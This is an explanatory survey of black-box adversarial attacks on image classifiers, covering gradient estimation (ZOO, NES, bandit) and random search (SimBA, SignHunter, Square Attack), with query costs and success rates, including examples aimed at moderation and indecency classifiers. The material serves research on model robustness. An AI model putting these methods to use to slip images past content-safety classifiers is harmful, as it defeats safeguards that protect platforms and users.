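# Adversarial attacks that see only a classifier's output probabilities, and the problem of choosing a target label

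## What can an attacker see and do when a classifier can only be queried?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gives a wrong answer. The input is usually a photograph, and the altered copy looks like the original to a person, but the classifier might mistake a cat for a fox. Research groups around Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy published early demonstrations in 2013. Most of the work that followed at first assumed that the attacker had full access to the model and could read its weights (the numbers learned in training) and compute exactly how each pixel affected the answer.

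Customers of an online classification service can send an image and get back labels, often with scores, but they cannot see the model's weights or compute its gradients. Researchers call this black-box access. A query is one input and its output, and the victim model is the classifier under attack. An attacker with black-box access can still find adversarial examples. The number of queries this takes depends heavily on how much information the service returns each time, especially when the attacker wants one particular wrong label.

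### From pixels to probabilities

A classifier receives an image as a long list of numbers. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) attacked InceptionV3, a network that takes pictures 299 pixels wide and 299 high, with three colour values per pixel. That makes 268,203 numbers, which in this literature usually range from 0 to 1. The network puts them through many layers of arithmetic and produces one number, called a logit, for each class it can name (a thousand if it was trained on the standard ImageNet collection of photographs). A logit can be of any size, positive or negative, and means little until compared with the others.

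The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

An attacker who sees all of a classifier's output probabilities also knows its logits, up to a constant that shifts them all equally and does not affect the output. This is because $\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the last term is the same for every class, so it cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another. For example, a classifier might give a photograph the logits 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. Their exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which total 23.80, so the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The natural logarithms of those probabilities are −0.17, −2.17 and −3.17, so cat leads dog by 2 and fox by 3, as in the logits.

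The logarithm is useful when the classifier assigns one class a probability close to 1. Suppose only two classes matter and a change to the image shrinks the gap between their logits from 12 to 10. The attacker has made real progress, but the gap between the probabilities has changed by less than 0.0001, and a service that rounds to four decimals would show the same output for both images.

### Budgets, goals and losses

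The perturbation budget ε makes "slightly" precise by setting the largest change allowed between the original image $x$ and the altered image $x'$. Two norms are commonly used to measure this change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, which Ilyas and colleagues used on ImageNet, each of the 268,203 values may move by up to 0.05, or about 13 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. An ℓ2 budget of 1 would let the attacker turn one value from fully dark to fully bright and leave the rest alone, or move all of them by about 0.002 each. Results under one norm don't convert simply to the other, so an attack's success is hard to interpret without the norm and the budget.

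An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, so with a thousand classes, 999 labels count as success. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives one label fixed in advance, called the target label.

To search for $x'$ the attacker needs a number that shows progress, which in machine learning goes by the name of a loss. Write $y$ for the correct label and $t$ for the target label, with probabilities and logits taken at the altered image. Two losses cover most of the literature:

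| Goal | Cross-entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | maximise $-\log p_y$ | minimise $z_y - \max_{j \neq y} z_j$ |
| Targeted | minimise $-\log p_t$ | minimise $\max_{j \neq t} z_j - z_t$ |

For the cat photograph above, the untargeted cross-entropy is 0.17 and the margin is 2. If the attacker wants the label "fox", the cross-entropy is 3.17 and the margin is 3. An attacker who sees only probabilities can replace $z$ with $\log p$ in the right-hand column and get the same values.

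One advantage of the margin is that its sign shows whether the attack has succeeded, with a negative value meaning success. Cross-entropy doesn't show this, because a target probability of 0.4 gives a cross-entropy of 0.92 both when the rivals are at 0.35 and 0.25, and the attack succeeds, and when a single rival is at 0.6, and it fails. However, computing the margin requires the strongest rival's score as well as the target's, while the targeted cross-entropy requires only the target's.

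Papers differ slightly in how they write these formulas. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) defines the untargeted margin as the top probability minus the second. This equals the probability gap between the correct label and its rival while the classifier is right, but it can never go below zero, and it starts to grow again once the classifier errs. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, describes the targeted attacker as maximising the loss with respect to the target label. For cross-entropy, the attacker should instead minimise this loss, because it falls as the target's probability rises.

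With the weights in hand, the standard way to lower such a loss is projected gradient descent. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the image, which is a list of 268,203 slopes, one for each value, showing how the loss would respond if that value rose a little. Backpropagation, the same procedure that trains the network, produces all of them in a single pass forward and back. The attacker then moves every value a small step η in the direction that lowers the loss, pulls back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, and repeats:

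$$x^{(s+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\left(x^{(s)} - \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla L(x^{(s)})\right)$$

Here $\Pi_\epsilon$ pulls values back within the budget. With η at 0.01 and ε at 0.05, five steps in the same direction take a pixel value to the edge of the budget. A black-box attacker, who lacks the weights, can still take steps and pull values back, and can learn the loss at any chosen image by querying the classifier, provided the output includes the scores that the loss needs. But the attacker can't compute the slopes directly. The attacker can estimate them from random probes, as the NES estimator does, search at random without them, or take them from a surrogate model, a classifier that the attacker has full access to and uses to guess how the victim model behaves.

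### What comes back from a query

Ilyas and colleagues distinguished settings by what the attacker can see, and later work has largely kept their divisions under various names. Papers often call an attack "score-based" if it uses scores and "decision-based" or "hard-label" if it uses only labels.

In the full-score setting, which Ilyas and colleagues treat as the plain black-box case, each query returns a score or probability for every class. This setting suits services with few categories, such as OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which developers use to screen text and images for harmful content. The endpoint returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories. Seven of these cover only text and return 0 when the input is an image alone, so an image attacker has six scores to work with. Each score is a separate confidence that the input belongs in that category, not a softmax output,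 so one image can score high on both "violence" and "violence/graphic". The rule about log-probabilities therefore does not apply, and an attacker would try to push one score below a threshold rather than raise one class above another. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the model behind the endpoint, so an image that evades detection now may be caught later.

In the top-k setting, which Ilyas and colleagues call partial information, each query returns scores for only the k highest-ranked classes. They give k = 5 as an example and include k = 1, where the attacker sees only the top label and its score. Their real-world example was Google Cloud Vision, which still fits this setting. According to Google Cloud's documentation, its label detection returns ten results by default, each with a score from 0 to 1. For a sample photograph of a street at night, the scores are 0.87 for "Street", 0.85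 for "Snapshot", 0.85 for "Town", 0.80 for "Night" and 0.71 for "Alley". These add up to more than 4, so they cannot be a probability distribution over the labels.

Truncation does little harm to an untargeted attacker, because the correct label normally starts at the top of the list. A targeted attacker usually finds the target label absent, and so has no probability to increase. Suya and colleagues consider top-k output the most likely situation for attacks on deployed classifiers, but among the 164 attacks in their survey they found only one designed for it, by Ilyas and colleagues.

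How much a service truncates its output can also depend on the customer's request. Clarifai, which sells image recognition, returns the 20 highest-scoring labels by default and up to 200 on request. Clarifai's *Prediction Parameters* also describes an option to request scores for only particular labels. An attacker who can use that option on the victim model can get the target label's score whatever its rank.

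In the label-only setting, the attacker sees no scores. Ilyas and colleagues define it as access to a list of k labels in order of probability, with a single label as the hardest case. Their 2018 example was photo-tagging in Google Photos. Suya and colleagues use "hard-label" for the single-label case alone. SafeSearch, another feature of Google Cloud Vision, is an example that can be checked against current documentation. For each of five categories, such as adult content and violence, it returns a phrase on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Google Cloud's *AnnotateImageResponse* explains that the coarse scale is meant to keep results stable when the model changes. SafeSearch is a borderline case, since five grades reveal more than a bare label would, but it shows that one company can return numbers from one feature and only words from another.

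### Limits on queries, and how to keep score

A limit on queries is separate from the level of output an attacker sees, although Ilyas and colleagues list a "query-limited" setting beside partial information and label-only. In their query-limited experiments, the attacker sees the probability of every class but can make only a limited number of queries. Any level of output can come with a tight limit on queries, a loose one or none. OpenAI's moderation endpoint returns full scores with a limit on use, and OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the model as free to use within certain rates. Suya and colleagues point to a case where nobody is counting the queries, in which the model runs on the attacker's own hardware inside a secure enclave, a protected region of the processor that hides the weights.

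Where a limit exists it may come from money, from time or from the attacker's wish to avoid notice. Ilyas and colleagues worked out the money for a Clarifai service that detects indecent images and in 2018 charged upwards of 2.40 dollars per thousand queries after the first 2,500. A million queries would have cost about 2,400 dollars. Their own targeted attack with full scores needed a median of 11,550 queries per image, which at that rate is roughly 28 dollars. With only the top label to go on, the median was 2.7 million, or some 6,500 dollars for one picture. (They ran both against InceptionV3, so the sums only illustrate the scale.)

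An attack's success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which it meets its goal within the query limit and the perturbation budget. The rate depends on which inputs are counted. The InceptionV3 network in these experiments classifies 78% of ImageNet images correctly, so an untargeted attack on randomly drawn images would score about 22% without changing any of them. For this reason, evaluations normally start from images that the victim model classifies correctly. The model's existing errors inflate the success rate less for targeted attacks, where Ilyas and colleagues counted an image as a failure if it ended up in a class that was neither the original nor the target.

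The other figure is the query count, the number of queries an attack makes for an image, which papers report as a mean or a median. The mean can be much higher than the median, because most images need relatively few queries and a few need very many. If an attack needs 1,000 queries for each of nine images and 100,000 for a tenth, the median is 1,000 and the mean is 10,900.

Failed runs make query counts even harder to compare. If the evaluator stops every run at 50,000 queries, the tenth image becomes a failure and the success rate drops from 100% to 90%. The mean over successful runs also drops, from 10,900 to 1,000, so the attack appears to need about eleven times fewer queries even though it succeeds on fewer images. Counting the failed run as 50,000 queries would give a mean of 5,900. Each of these is a defensible way to report the same attack, so a reader comparing two papers needs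 to know which method and query limit each one used. Ilyas and colleagues, for instance, report medians but not means. Their full-score attack succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images with a limit of a million queries, so the treatment of failures hardly matters there, because so few can barely shift a median.

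## How can a gradient be estimated from probabilities alone?

Anyone who can evaluate a function can measure its slope without knowing the formula behind it. The attacker raises one pixel value slightly and queries the victim model, then lowers the same value by the same amount and queries again. The difference in loss, divided by the distance between the two inputs, approximates the slope for that value. This is the method of finite differences. For pixel value $i$ and a small number $h$,

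$$\hat g_i = \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

where $e_i$ is 1 at value $i$ and 0 everywhere else. In the full-score setting the method always works in principle.

An image for InceptionV3 has 299 × 299 × 3 values, so estimating one gradient with two queries per value takes 536,406 queries. At Clarifai's 2018 price, that would have cost nearly 1,300 dollars, and projected gradient descent needs a new gradient at every step. A one-sided version, which raises each value in turn and compares the output with that for the unchanged image, takes 268,204 queries but is less accurate.

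### Updating a few pixels at a time

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) uses coordinate descent, which updates the image without first computing the whole gradient. The attack picks a pixel value at random, estimates its slope with two queries, changes that value immediately and repeats the process with another. In practice, it handles 128 values per round, using 256 queries. The loss is the margin in log-probabilities plus a penalty on the squared ℓ2 length of the change, so the attack searches for a small change instead of staying inside a fixed budget. Adam, a standard optimiser in network training that keeps a running average of past slopes, determines how far each value moves. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also tried Newton's method, which takes curvature into account, but Adam was usually faster and left smaller changes.

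On small images, this worked nearly as well as having the classifier's weights. Targeted attacks succeeded 98.9% of the time on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 96.8% of the time on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. The changes to the images were about as small as those made by a leading white-box attack.

To reduce the work further for ImageNet pictures, Chen and colleagues optimised a small noise image of 32 × 32 × 3 values and enlarged it to full size before adding it to the photograph. This cut the number of unknowns from 268,203 to 3,072. In an untargeted test on 150 photographs, the attack had a success rate of 88.9% with 1,500 rounds per image. Those rounds used 384,000 queries per image, fewer than it would take to estimate one full gradient for the full-size image.

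They reported only one targeted attack on ImageNet, using a hard case, a photograph of a bagel on which their untargeted attack had already failed. InceptionV3 gave "bagel" 97.0% and the target label, "grand piano", 0.0006%. The attack began with the small noise image, enlarged it twice and concentrated on the regions that had changed most. It first succeeded in round 15,227, after roughly 3.9 million queries. In the finished image "grand piano" ranked first with just over 0.6%, so the attack had spread the probability thinly across a thousand classes without making the classifier confident in the target. Without the gradual enlargement, the attack had not succeeded after 20,000 rounds. One image shows that such an attack is possible but isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

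### Moving pixels in groups

*Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms* (Bhagoji, He and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to use fewer queries by changing several pixel values together. The method splits the values into random groups of eight, raises and then lowers each group, and assigns the group's average slope to every value in it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which form 384 groups, so estimating a gradient takes 768 queries instead of 6,144.

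With groups of a fixed size, the number of queries still grows with the size of the image. An attacker can avoid this by fixing the number of directions to probe. Bhagoji and colleagues did this with principal components, the directions in which a collection of typical images varies most. Probing 400 of them takes 800 queries for an image of any size, but the attacker needs images that resemble the victim model's training data.

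They compared the methods in ten-step targeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 network, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Full finite differences succeeded on every image with 61,440 queries. With about 8,000 queries, random groups succeeded on 97% of images and principal components on 81%. By their count, ZOO needed about 510,000 queries for an image of this size. They also used random groups to attack a Clarifai model that detects indecent images, and fooled it on 20 of 21 pictures with around 200 queries each. That model has only two labels, so the attack had only one wrong label to reach, which is much easier than reaching a specific label among a thousand.

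### Random directions: the NES estimator

Ilyas and colleagues probed the classifier by changing every pixel value at once, each by a random amount. Their estimator comes from natural evolution strategies (NES), a family of methods for optimising a function without derivatives.

The derivation begins by swapping the loss for a slightly blurred version of it. Let $\pi(\theta|x)$ be a Gaussian distribution of images $\theta$ centred on the current image $x$, with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. The smoothed objective is the average loss over this cloud of noisy copies:

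$$J(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi(\theta|x)}[L(\theta)] = \int L(\theta)\,\pi(\theta|x)\,d\theta$$

If σ is small, the gradient of $J$ is close to that of $L$. In $J$, $x$ appears only in $\pi$, whose formula the attacker knows, so the attacker can differentiate $J$ by differentiating $\pi$ rather than the victim model.

The next step uses the log-derivative identity, $\nabla_x \pi = \pi\,\nabla_x \log \pi$, which follows from the rule for differentiating a logarithm. Putting it into the integral turns the result back into an average:

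$$\nabla J(x) = \int L(\theta)\,\nabla_x\pi(\theta|x)\,d\theta = \mathbb{E}_{\pi(\theta|x)}\left[L(\theta)\,\nabla_x \log \pi(\theta|x)\right]$$

This is the useful form, because an attacker can approximate an average by drawing random images and querying them.

For a Gaussian the remaining gradient is simple. Write each noisy copy as $\theta = x + \sigma\delta$, where δ is a list of independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution. Apart from a constant, $\log \pi$ is $-\|\theta - x\|^2 / 2\sigma^2$, and its gradient with respect to $x$ is $(\theta - x)/\sigma^2$, or $\delta/\sigma$. So

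$$\nabla J(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[L(x + \sigma\delta)\,\delta\right]$$

Each random direction counts in proportion to the loss found there, and the weighted average points uphill.

Used as it stands, this formula gives a very noisy estimate. Nearly all of $L(x + \sigma\delta)$ is just $L(x)$, which is the same in every direction and reveals nothing about the slope, and dividing by a σ of 0.001 magnifies it a thousandfold. Ilyas and colleagues therefore drew directions in pairs of opposite sign, δ and −δ, so that the constant part cancels. With $m$ pairs the estimate is

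$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2\sigma m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[L(x + \sigma\delta_i) - L(x - \sigma\delta_i)\right]\delta_i$$

Each term is now a finite difference along a random direction. *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the same work, makes this link explicit and adds that random directions in a space this large are almost perpendicular, so the probes hardly overlap.

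Suppose an image has two pixel values, the loss is linear near that image with true gradient (0.4, −0.2), and σ is 0.1. The first direction is (1, 0.5). Moving along it by σ raises the loss by 0.1 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.03, and moving the opposite way lowers it by 0.03. Dividing the difference of 0.06 by 2σ gives a slope of 0.3, and multiplying the direction by that slope gives (0.3, 0.15). The second direction, (−0.5, 1), has a slope of −0.4 and contributes (0.2, −0.4). The average of the two contributions is (0.25, −0.125).

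After four queries, the estimate points in the same direction as the true gradient and is 0.625 times as long. The length doesn't matter because the attacker uses only the signs. The direction is exact because there are two probes for two pixel values, and the probes are perpendicular and equally long. After only the first pair of queries, the estimate was (0.3, 0.15), which has the wrong sign for the second value.

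### How rough the estimate is, and why it suffices

At full size the attacker has far fewer probes than pixel values, and the estimate is much worse. A good measure of its quality is the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient, which is 1 when they agree in direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. On average, the estimate's component along the true gradient $g$ equals the full length of $g$. But each random direction also brings in a great deal of movement that has nothing to do with $g$, and the expected squared length of the estimate is $\|g\|^2 (m + d + 1)/m$ for $m$ pairs in $d$ dimensions. Dividing one length by the other gives

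$$\cos(\hat g, g) \approx \sqrt{\frac{m}{m + d + 1}}$$

With 25 pairs of queries and 268,203 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients is 0.01, which corresponds to about 89.4 degrees. If the true slopes are roughly normally distributed, such an estimate gets 50.3% of their signs right, compared with 50% for random guessing. Reaching a cosine of 0.5 would take nearly 180,000 queries per gradient.

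An attack can still succeed with estimates this poor. When steps are small, the part of each step at right angles to the gradient barely changes the loss, so it does little harm. Its direction also varies from step to step, so over many steps these parts mostly cancel. The small useful parts add up as long as the gradient keeps roughly the same direction. If the gradient didn't change, 231 steps of 25 pairs would amount to one estimate from 5,775 pairs, with a cosine of about 0.15. Taking signs and pulling values back within the budget lower this somewhat. Ilyas and colleagues also used momentum, which does some of this averaging directly by carrying part of each step into the next.

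The size of the perturbation budget also suggests that a precise gradient estimate matters less here than in most optimisation problems. If all 268,203 values move by 0.05, the change has an ℓ2 length of about 26. In the ZOO experiments, a white-box untargeted attack on the same network design needed an average length of only 0.37. A change that used the whole budget would move that far in the right direction even if its cosine with that direction were 0.014. This comparison is rough, since a targeted attack needs a larger change and the loss is not linear over such distances.

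In *Prior Convictions* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry deliberately corrupted true gradients. They kept the correct sign for a random 20% of pixel values, drew the other signs at random and took a single step of 0.05. The classifier then mislabelled more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Half of the random signs are correct by chance, so about 60% of all signs were correct, far more than in one NES estimate. A crude gradient is therefore enough for an untargeted attack, but an NES attacker still has to accumulate many estimates to reach even that quality.

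### What NES achieved on ImageNet

In their main test, Ilyas and colleagues attacked InceptionV3 with 1,000 images, each given a random target label. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of the images with a median of 11,550 queries. Each gradient estimate used 50 queries with σ at 0.001, so the median attack took 231 steps, each of which moved pixel values by 0.01. Half of the images needed at most about 2% of the queries that one full finite-difference gradient takes.

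The 2017 version reports a mean of 24,780 queries for an experiment with the same number of images, perturbation budget, query limit and success rate. A few images that needed very many queries would put the mean this far above the median, and failures may account for part of the gap. Eight images in a thousand failed, and if each counted as the full million queries allowed, they would add 8,000 to the mean. On CIFAR-10, the same attack succeeded on 99.6% of images with a mean of 4,910 queries.

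Ilyas and colleagues say that NES needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient estimation. The 3.9 million queries used in the bagel attack are consistent with that, but the attack was on a single picture chosen for its difficulty. The 2018 version does not compare NES directly with ZOO, because ZOO minimises the ℓ2 length of the perturbation and NES keeps it within an ℓ∞ bound.

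Bhagoji and colleagues compared their random groups with SPSA, a close relative of NES that also uses random directions. On CIFAR-10, with 7,680 queries per image, random groups succeeded in 99% of untargeted attacks and SPSA in 88%. SPSA was also more sensitive to step size. However, they spent only two queries on each SPSA step, while Ilyas and colleagues spent 50 on each NES step, so the comparison is weak evidence about NES as its designers used it.

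In the 2017 experiments, Ilyas and colleagues also tried a harder goal. For ten images, they looked for changes that would produce the target label even when the picture was rotated by up to 30 degrees either way. With a perturbation budget of 0.1, the finished images were classified as the target label in 95.7% of random rotations, and the attack used a mean of 3.78 million queries per image.

### Reusing what earlier queries revealed

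NES starts from nothing at every step: it estimates a gradient, moves, throws the estimate away and draws new directions. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues asked whether anyone could do better with the same number of queries. They compared NES with least squares, which treats each measured slope as an equation and picks the shortest gradient that satisfies them all. They argued that the two nearly coincide when queries are far fewer than pixel values, and that least squares is the best possible estimator for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. (Their explicit bound on the gap is weak. For 100 queries on an ImageNet-sized picture it allows a difference of 1.25 times the squared length of the gradient, and the difference can never exceed 1 times that. The near-perpendicularity of random directions is better support for the claim.)

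However, an attacker knows something about the gradient before estimating it. Successive gradients along an NES attack are similar, with a cosine of about 0.9. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar slopes, so averaging the gradient over small square tiles leaves its direction nearly unchanged. Tiles of 6 × 6 pixels reduce the 268,203 unknowns to about 7,450. By the formula above, 25 pairs in that smaller space give a cosine of 0.06 with the tiled gradient, six times the earlier value.

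Ilyas and colleagues built both facts into an attack based on bandit optimisation, a framework for making repeated choices when each choice reveals only its own payoff. The attack keeps a running guess $v$ at the gradient. In each round it draws a random direction $u$ and tests whether $v$ would be a better guess if it leaned towards $u$ or away from it. For a loss that the attacker wants to raise, and small constants $a$, $b$ and $h$, the basic update is

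$$v \leftarrow v + h\,\frac{L(x + a(v + bu)) - L(x + a(v - bu))}{ab}\,u$$

The attack then moves the image a step along $v$ and keeps $v$ for the next round. Each round takes two queries. Because neighbouring pixels are similar, the attack stores one number per tile and colour in $v$ and $u$, and enlarges both to full size before each query.

They tested the attack on 10,000 ImageNet images with InceptionV3 as the victim model. The attacks were untargeted, with at most 10,000 queries per image. These are the ℓ∞ results:

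| Attack | Failed | Mean queries, successes only | Mean queries on images that NES solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandit, previous gradient only | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Bandit, previous gradient and tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |

On the images that both methods could solve, reusing the previous gradient used 30% fewer queries than NES. Its query count in the second column is slightly higher only because it also solves harder images.

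Under an ℓ2 budget, the full bandit attack failed on 15.5% of images and NES on 34.4%. But against VGG16, an older network, the bandit attack failed more often under the ℓ2 budget, on 17.2% of images compared with 11.6% for NES. Ilyas and colleagues had tuned the settings only for InceptionV3. They expected the method to work for targeted attacks too, but did not test this.

### Which estimators are still in use

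These results date from 2017 and 2018. Many later refinements keep the random directions but make better use of the classifier's outputs. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) describes one from 2020 called ZO-NGD. It measures slopes along random directions, uses the same queries to estimate how the class probabilities respond to each change, and then uses that estimate to rescale its step.

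Probing random directions remains the standard way to estimate the gradient. Javeri and colleagues present the one-sided form as widely used. It compares each probe with the unchanged image, so 50 queries cover 49 directions instead of the two-sided form's 25, but errors due to the curvature of the loss no longer cancel. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) still lists ZOO, NES and the bandit attack among the notable gradient estimation methods.

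*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind ZOO) runs three of these estimators inside an image generator: paired NES, a one-sided version called ZOsignSGD, and the bandit update. The attack changes the generator's compressed description of a picture rather than its pixels. With 720 queries per image, it reduced the average accuracy of eleven classifiers to 12.1%. It doesn't limit how much any pixel can change, so this figure can't be compared with results for a budget of 0.05.

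The estimator can use any number that a query yields, so it also works when the victim model returns no probabilities. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the paired form to DeepSeek-OCR, which transcribes pictures of documents, and used the similarity between two transcriptions as the loss. The probes had to be large enough to survive rounding and JPEG compression. The σ of 0.001 in the ImageNet experiments is about a quarter of one step on a scale from 0 to 255, so rounding alone would erase most of a probe that size. In the pilot, the attack ruined some demonstration pages, but none of the nine pages in the formal untargeted test met the threshold for success, and targeted rewriting failed.

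Work on the estimator continues, mostly in general optimisation research that uses adversarial attacks as a test case. *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (2025) introduces a less noisy version that needed 5.92 times fewer iterations than the plain one to fool a small MNIST network. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (2026) reports a threefold speed-up on a similar test, or fourfold when the attack reuses earlier queries. Both papers call their baseline "Vanilla ZOO", but in at least the second, this means plain random directions, not the pixel-by-pixel attack of 2017. Both also count iterations, so the number of queries depends on how many probes each iteration uses, and a small digit classifier is far easier to fool than an ImageNet network.

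The bandit attack is still a common benchmark. Javeri and colleagues ran it against an undefended ResNet-50 on ImageNet, untargeted, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries. It succeeded on 87% of images with a mean of 252 queries. Square Attack, which searches at random and never estimates a gradient, succeeded on 99% with a mean of 134.

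## How do attacks work that search without estimating a gradient?

An attacker who can measure the loss can also lower it by trial and error, without working out any slopes. The attacker proposes a change to the image, queries the victim model and keeps the change only if the loss has fallen. This is random search, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, trace to work by Rastrigin in 1963. For the current altered image $x'$, a proposed change δ and a loss that the attacker wants to lower, the rule is

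$$x' \leftarrow \begin{cases} \Pi_\epsilon(x' + \delta) & \text{if } L(\Pi_\epsilon(x' + \delta)) < L(x') \\ x' & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The attacker tests each proposed change with one query and can keep it immediately. NES, by contrast, uses 50 queries on tiny probes before it updates the image.

Take again the photograph to which the classifier gives cat 0.844, dog 0.114 and fox 0.042. For an untargeted attacker, the margin in log-probabilities starts at 2.00. Five made-up proposals might go like this:

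| Proposal | Cat | Dog | Fox | Margin | Margin to beat | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.67 | 2.00 | keep |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 2.15 | 1.67 | reject |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1.96 | 1.67 | reject |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 1.67 | keep |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.45 | keep, attack succeeds |

The third proposal lowered the probability of "cat" slightly but lowered that of "dog", the next most likely label, by more, so the margin rose. An attacker trying only to lower the probability of "cat" would have kept the proposal, as would a targeted attacker who wanted "fox", whose probability more than doubled.

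The rule uses the loss only to check whether a proposed change is an improvement, so it needs good proposals but not an accurate gradient estimate. Adding slight random noise to the whole image lowers the loss about half the time, but only by a tiny amount, because such noise is almost perpendicular to the gradient. These attacks differ mainly in what they propose instead of such noise.

### SimBA: one direction at a time

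*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimBA, which picks a random direction from a prepared set and takes a step of 0.2 along it. SimBA keeps the step if the probability of the correct label falls. Otherwise it tries the same step backwards, and if that fails too, it discards the direction. An update takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average.

In the simplest version, each direction is one colour value of one pixel. In a second version, SimBA-DCT, each direction is one of the waves into which the discrete cosine transform splits an image, and the attack tries the broadest waves first. In a test on ResNet-50, a step one way or the other lowered the correct label's probability for 98% of the wave directions and 73% of the pixel directions.

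Guo and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet images. In untargeted attacks, the pixel version succeeded on 98.6% of the images, with a mean of 1,665 queries. It succeeded on all of them in targeted attacks, with a mean of 7,899 queries. The wave version typically needed fewer queries, with a targeted median of 4,854 compared with 7,038 for the pixel version, but its targeted success rate was lower, at 96.5%.

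SimBA was also used against Google Cloud Vision to try to remove the three top labels of each photograph. It succeeded on about 70% of 50 images within 5,000 queries, which cost $7.50 per image at the time. After the attack, the service labeled one picture of camera equipment "Weapon" and "Gun" at 94% each, although the attack had no target label.

All the directions are perpendicular and SimBA uses each only once, so no step cancels another. After $T$ steps the change has an ℓ2 length of $0.2\sqrt{T}$. But SimBA can't undo a bad step, and it uses up an ℓ2 budget of 5 after 625 steps. Andriushchenko and colleagues saw its success rate stop rising once the change reached that length.

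*Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) reports that directions derived from gradients did about as well as a well-tuned set of waves. Choosing better directions may therefore do little to improve a search through one fixed list.

### SignHunter: finding the signs in groups

Successful attacks under an ℓ∞ budget usually change nearly every pixel value by the full ε, so the attacker mainly needs to know the sign of each change, meaning whether to raise or lower the value. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) introduced SignHunter, which searches for these signs in groups. It might start by raising every value. It then tries reversing all the signs at once, followed by those in each half, each quarter and so on, and keeps a reversal only if the loss improves.

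Suppose the attacker wants to raise the loss, and four values have slopes of 0.4, 0.3, −0.5 and 0.1. Raising all four by ε changes the loss by 0.3ε. Reversing the sign of all four changes gives −0.3ε, and reversing only the first two gives −1.1ε, so the attacker rejects both. Reversing only the last two gives 1.1ε, so the attacker keeps that change.

After these four queries, three of the four signs are right. The last is wrong because the group's result depends on its steepest slopes, and −0.5 outweighed 0.1. Testing each value separately corrects this but takes four more queries.

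In the worst case, finding every sign in an InceptionV3 image this way would take about a million queries, four times as many as testing each value separately. But the attack can stop as soon as the label changes. In tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues, the median untargeted attack on InceptionV3 took 95 queries. At that point, SignHunter is still reversing signs in groups of about 4,200 values.

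Javeri and colleagues classify this attack as a search, but *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) lists it with gradient estimation.

### Square Attack: patches at the edge of the budget

Square Attack also keeps pixel values at the edge of the budget, but it changes values that lie together in the picture. The ℓ∞ version works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour in each stripe up or down by ε at random. Query the result, and stop if the attack has already succeeded.
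2. Pick a square at a random position, with a side length set by the schedule.
3. For each of the three colours, choose a sign at random and set every value in the square to the original plus ε or the original minus ε.
4. Query the new image. Keep the square if the loss has fallen, and otherwise restore what was there.
5. Return to step 2 until the attack succeeds or the queries run out.

Pixel values near 0 or 1 may change by less, because they must stay valid. In the untargeted attacks, the first squares cover 5% of the image, so they are 67 pixels wide for InceptionV3. With 10,000 queries available, the area halves after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 iterations, and then four more times, leaving squares 4 pixels wide. The large squares make rough progress early, and the small ones refine it. Unlike SimBA, the attack can return to the same pixels and overwrite an earlier change.

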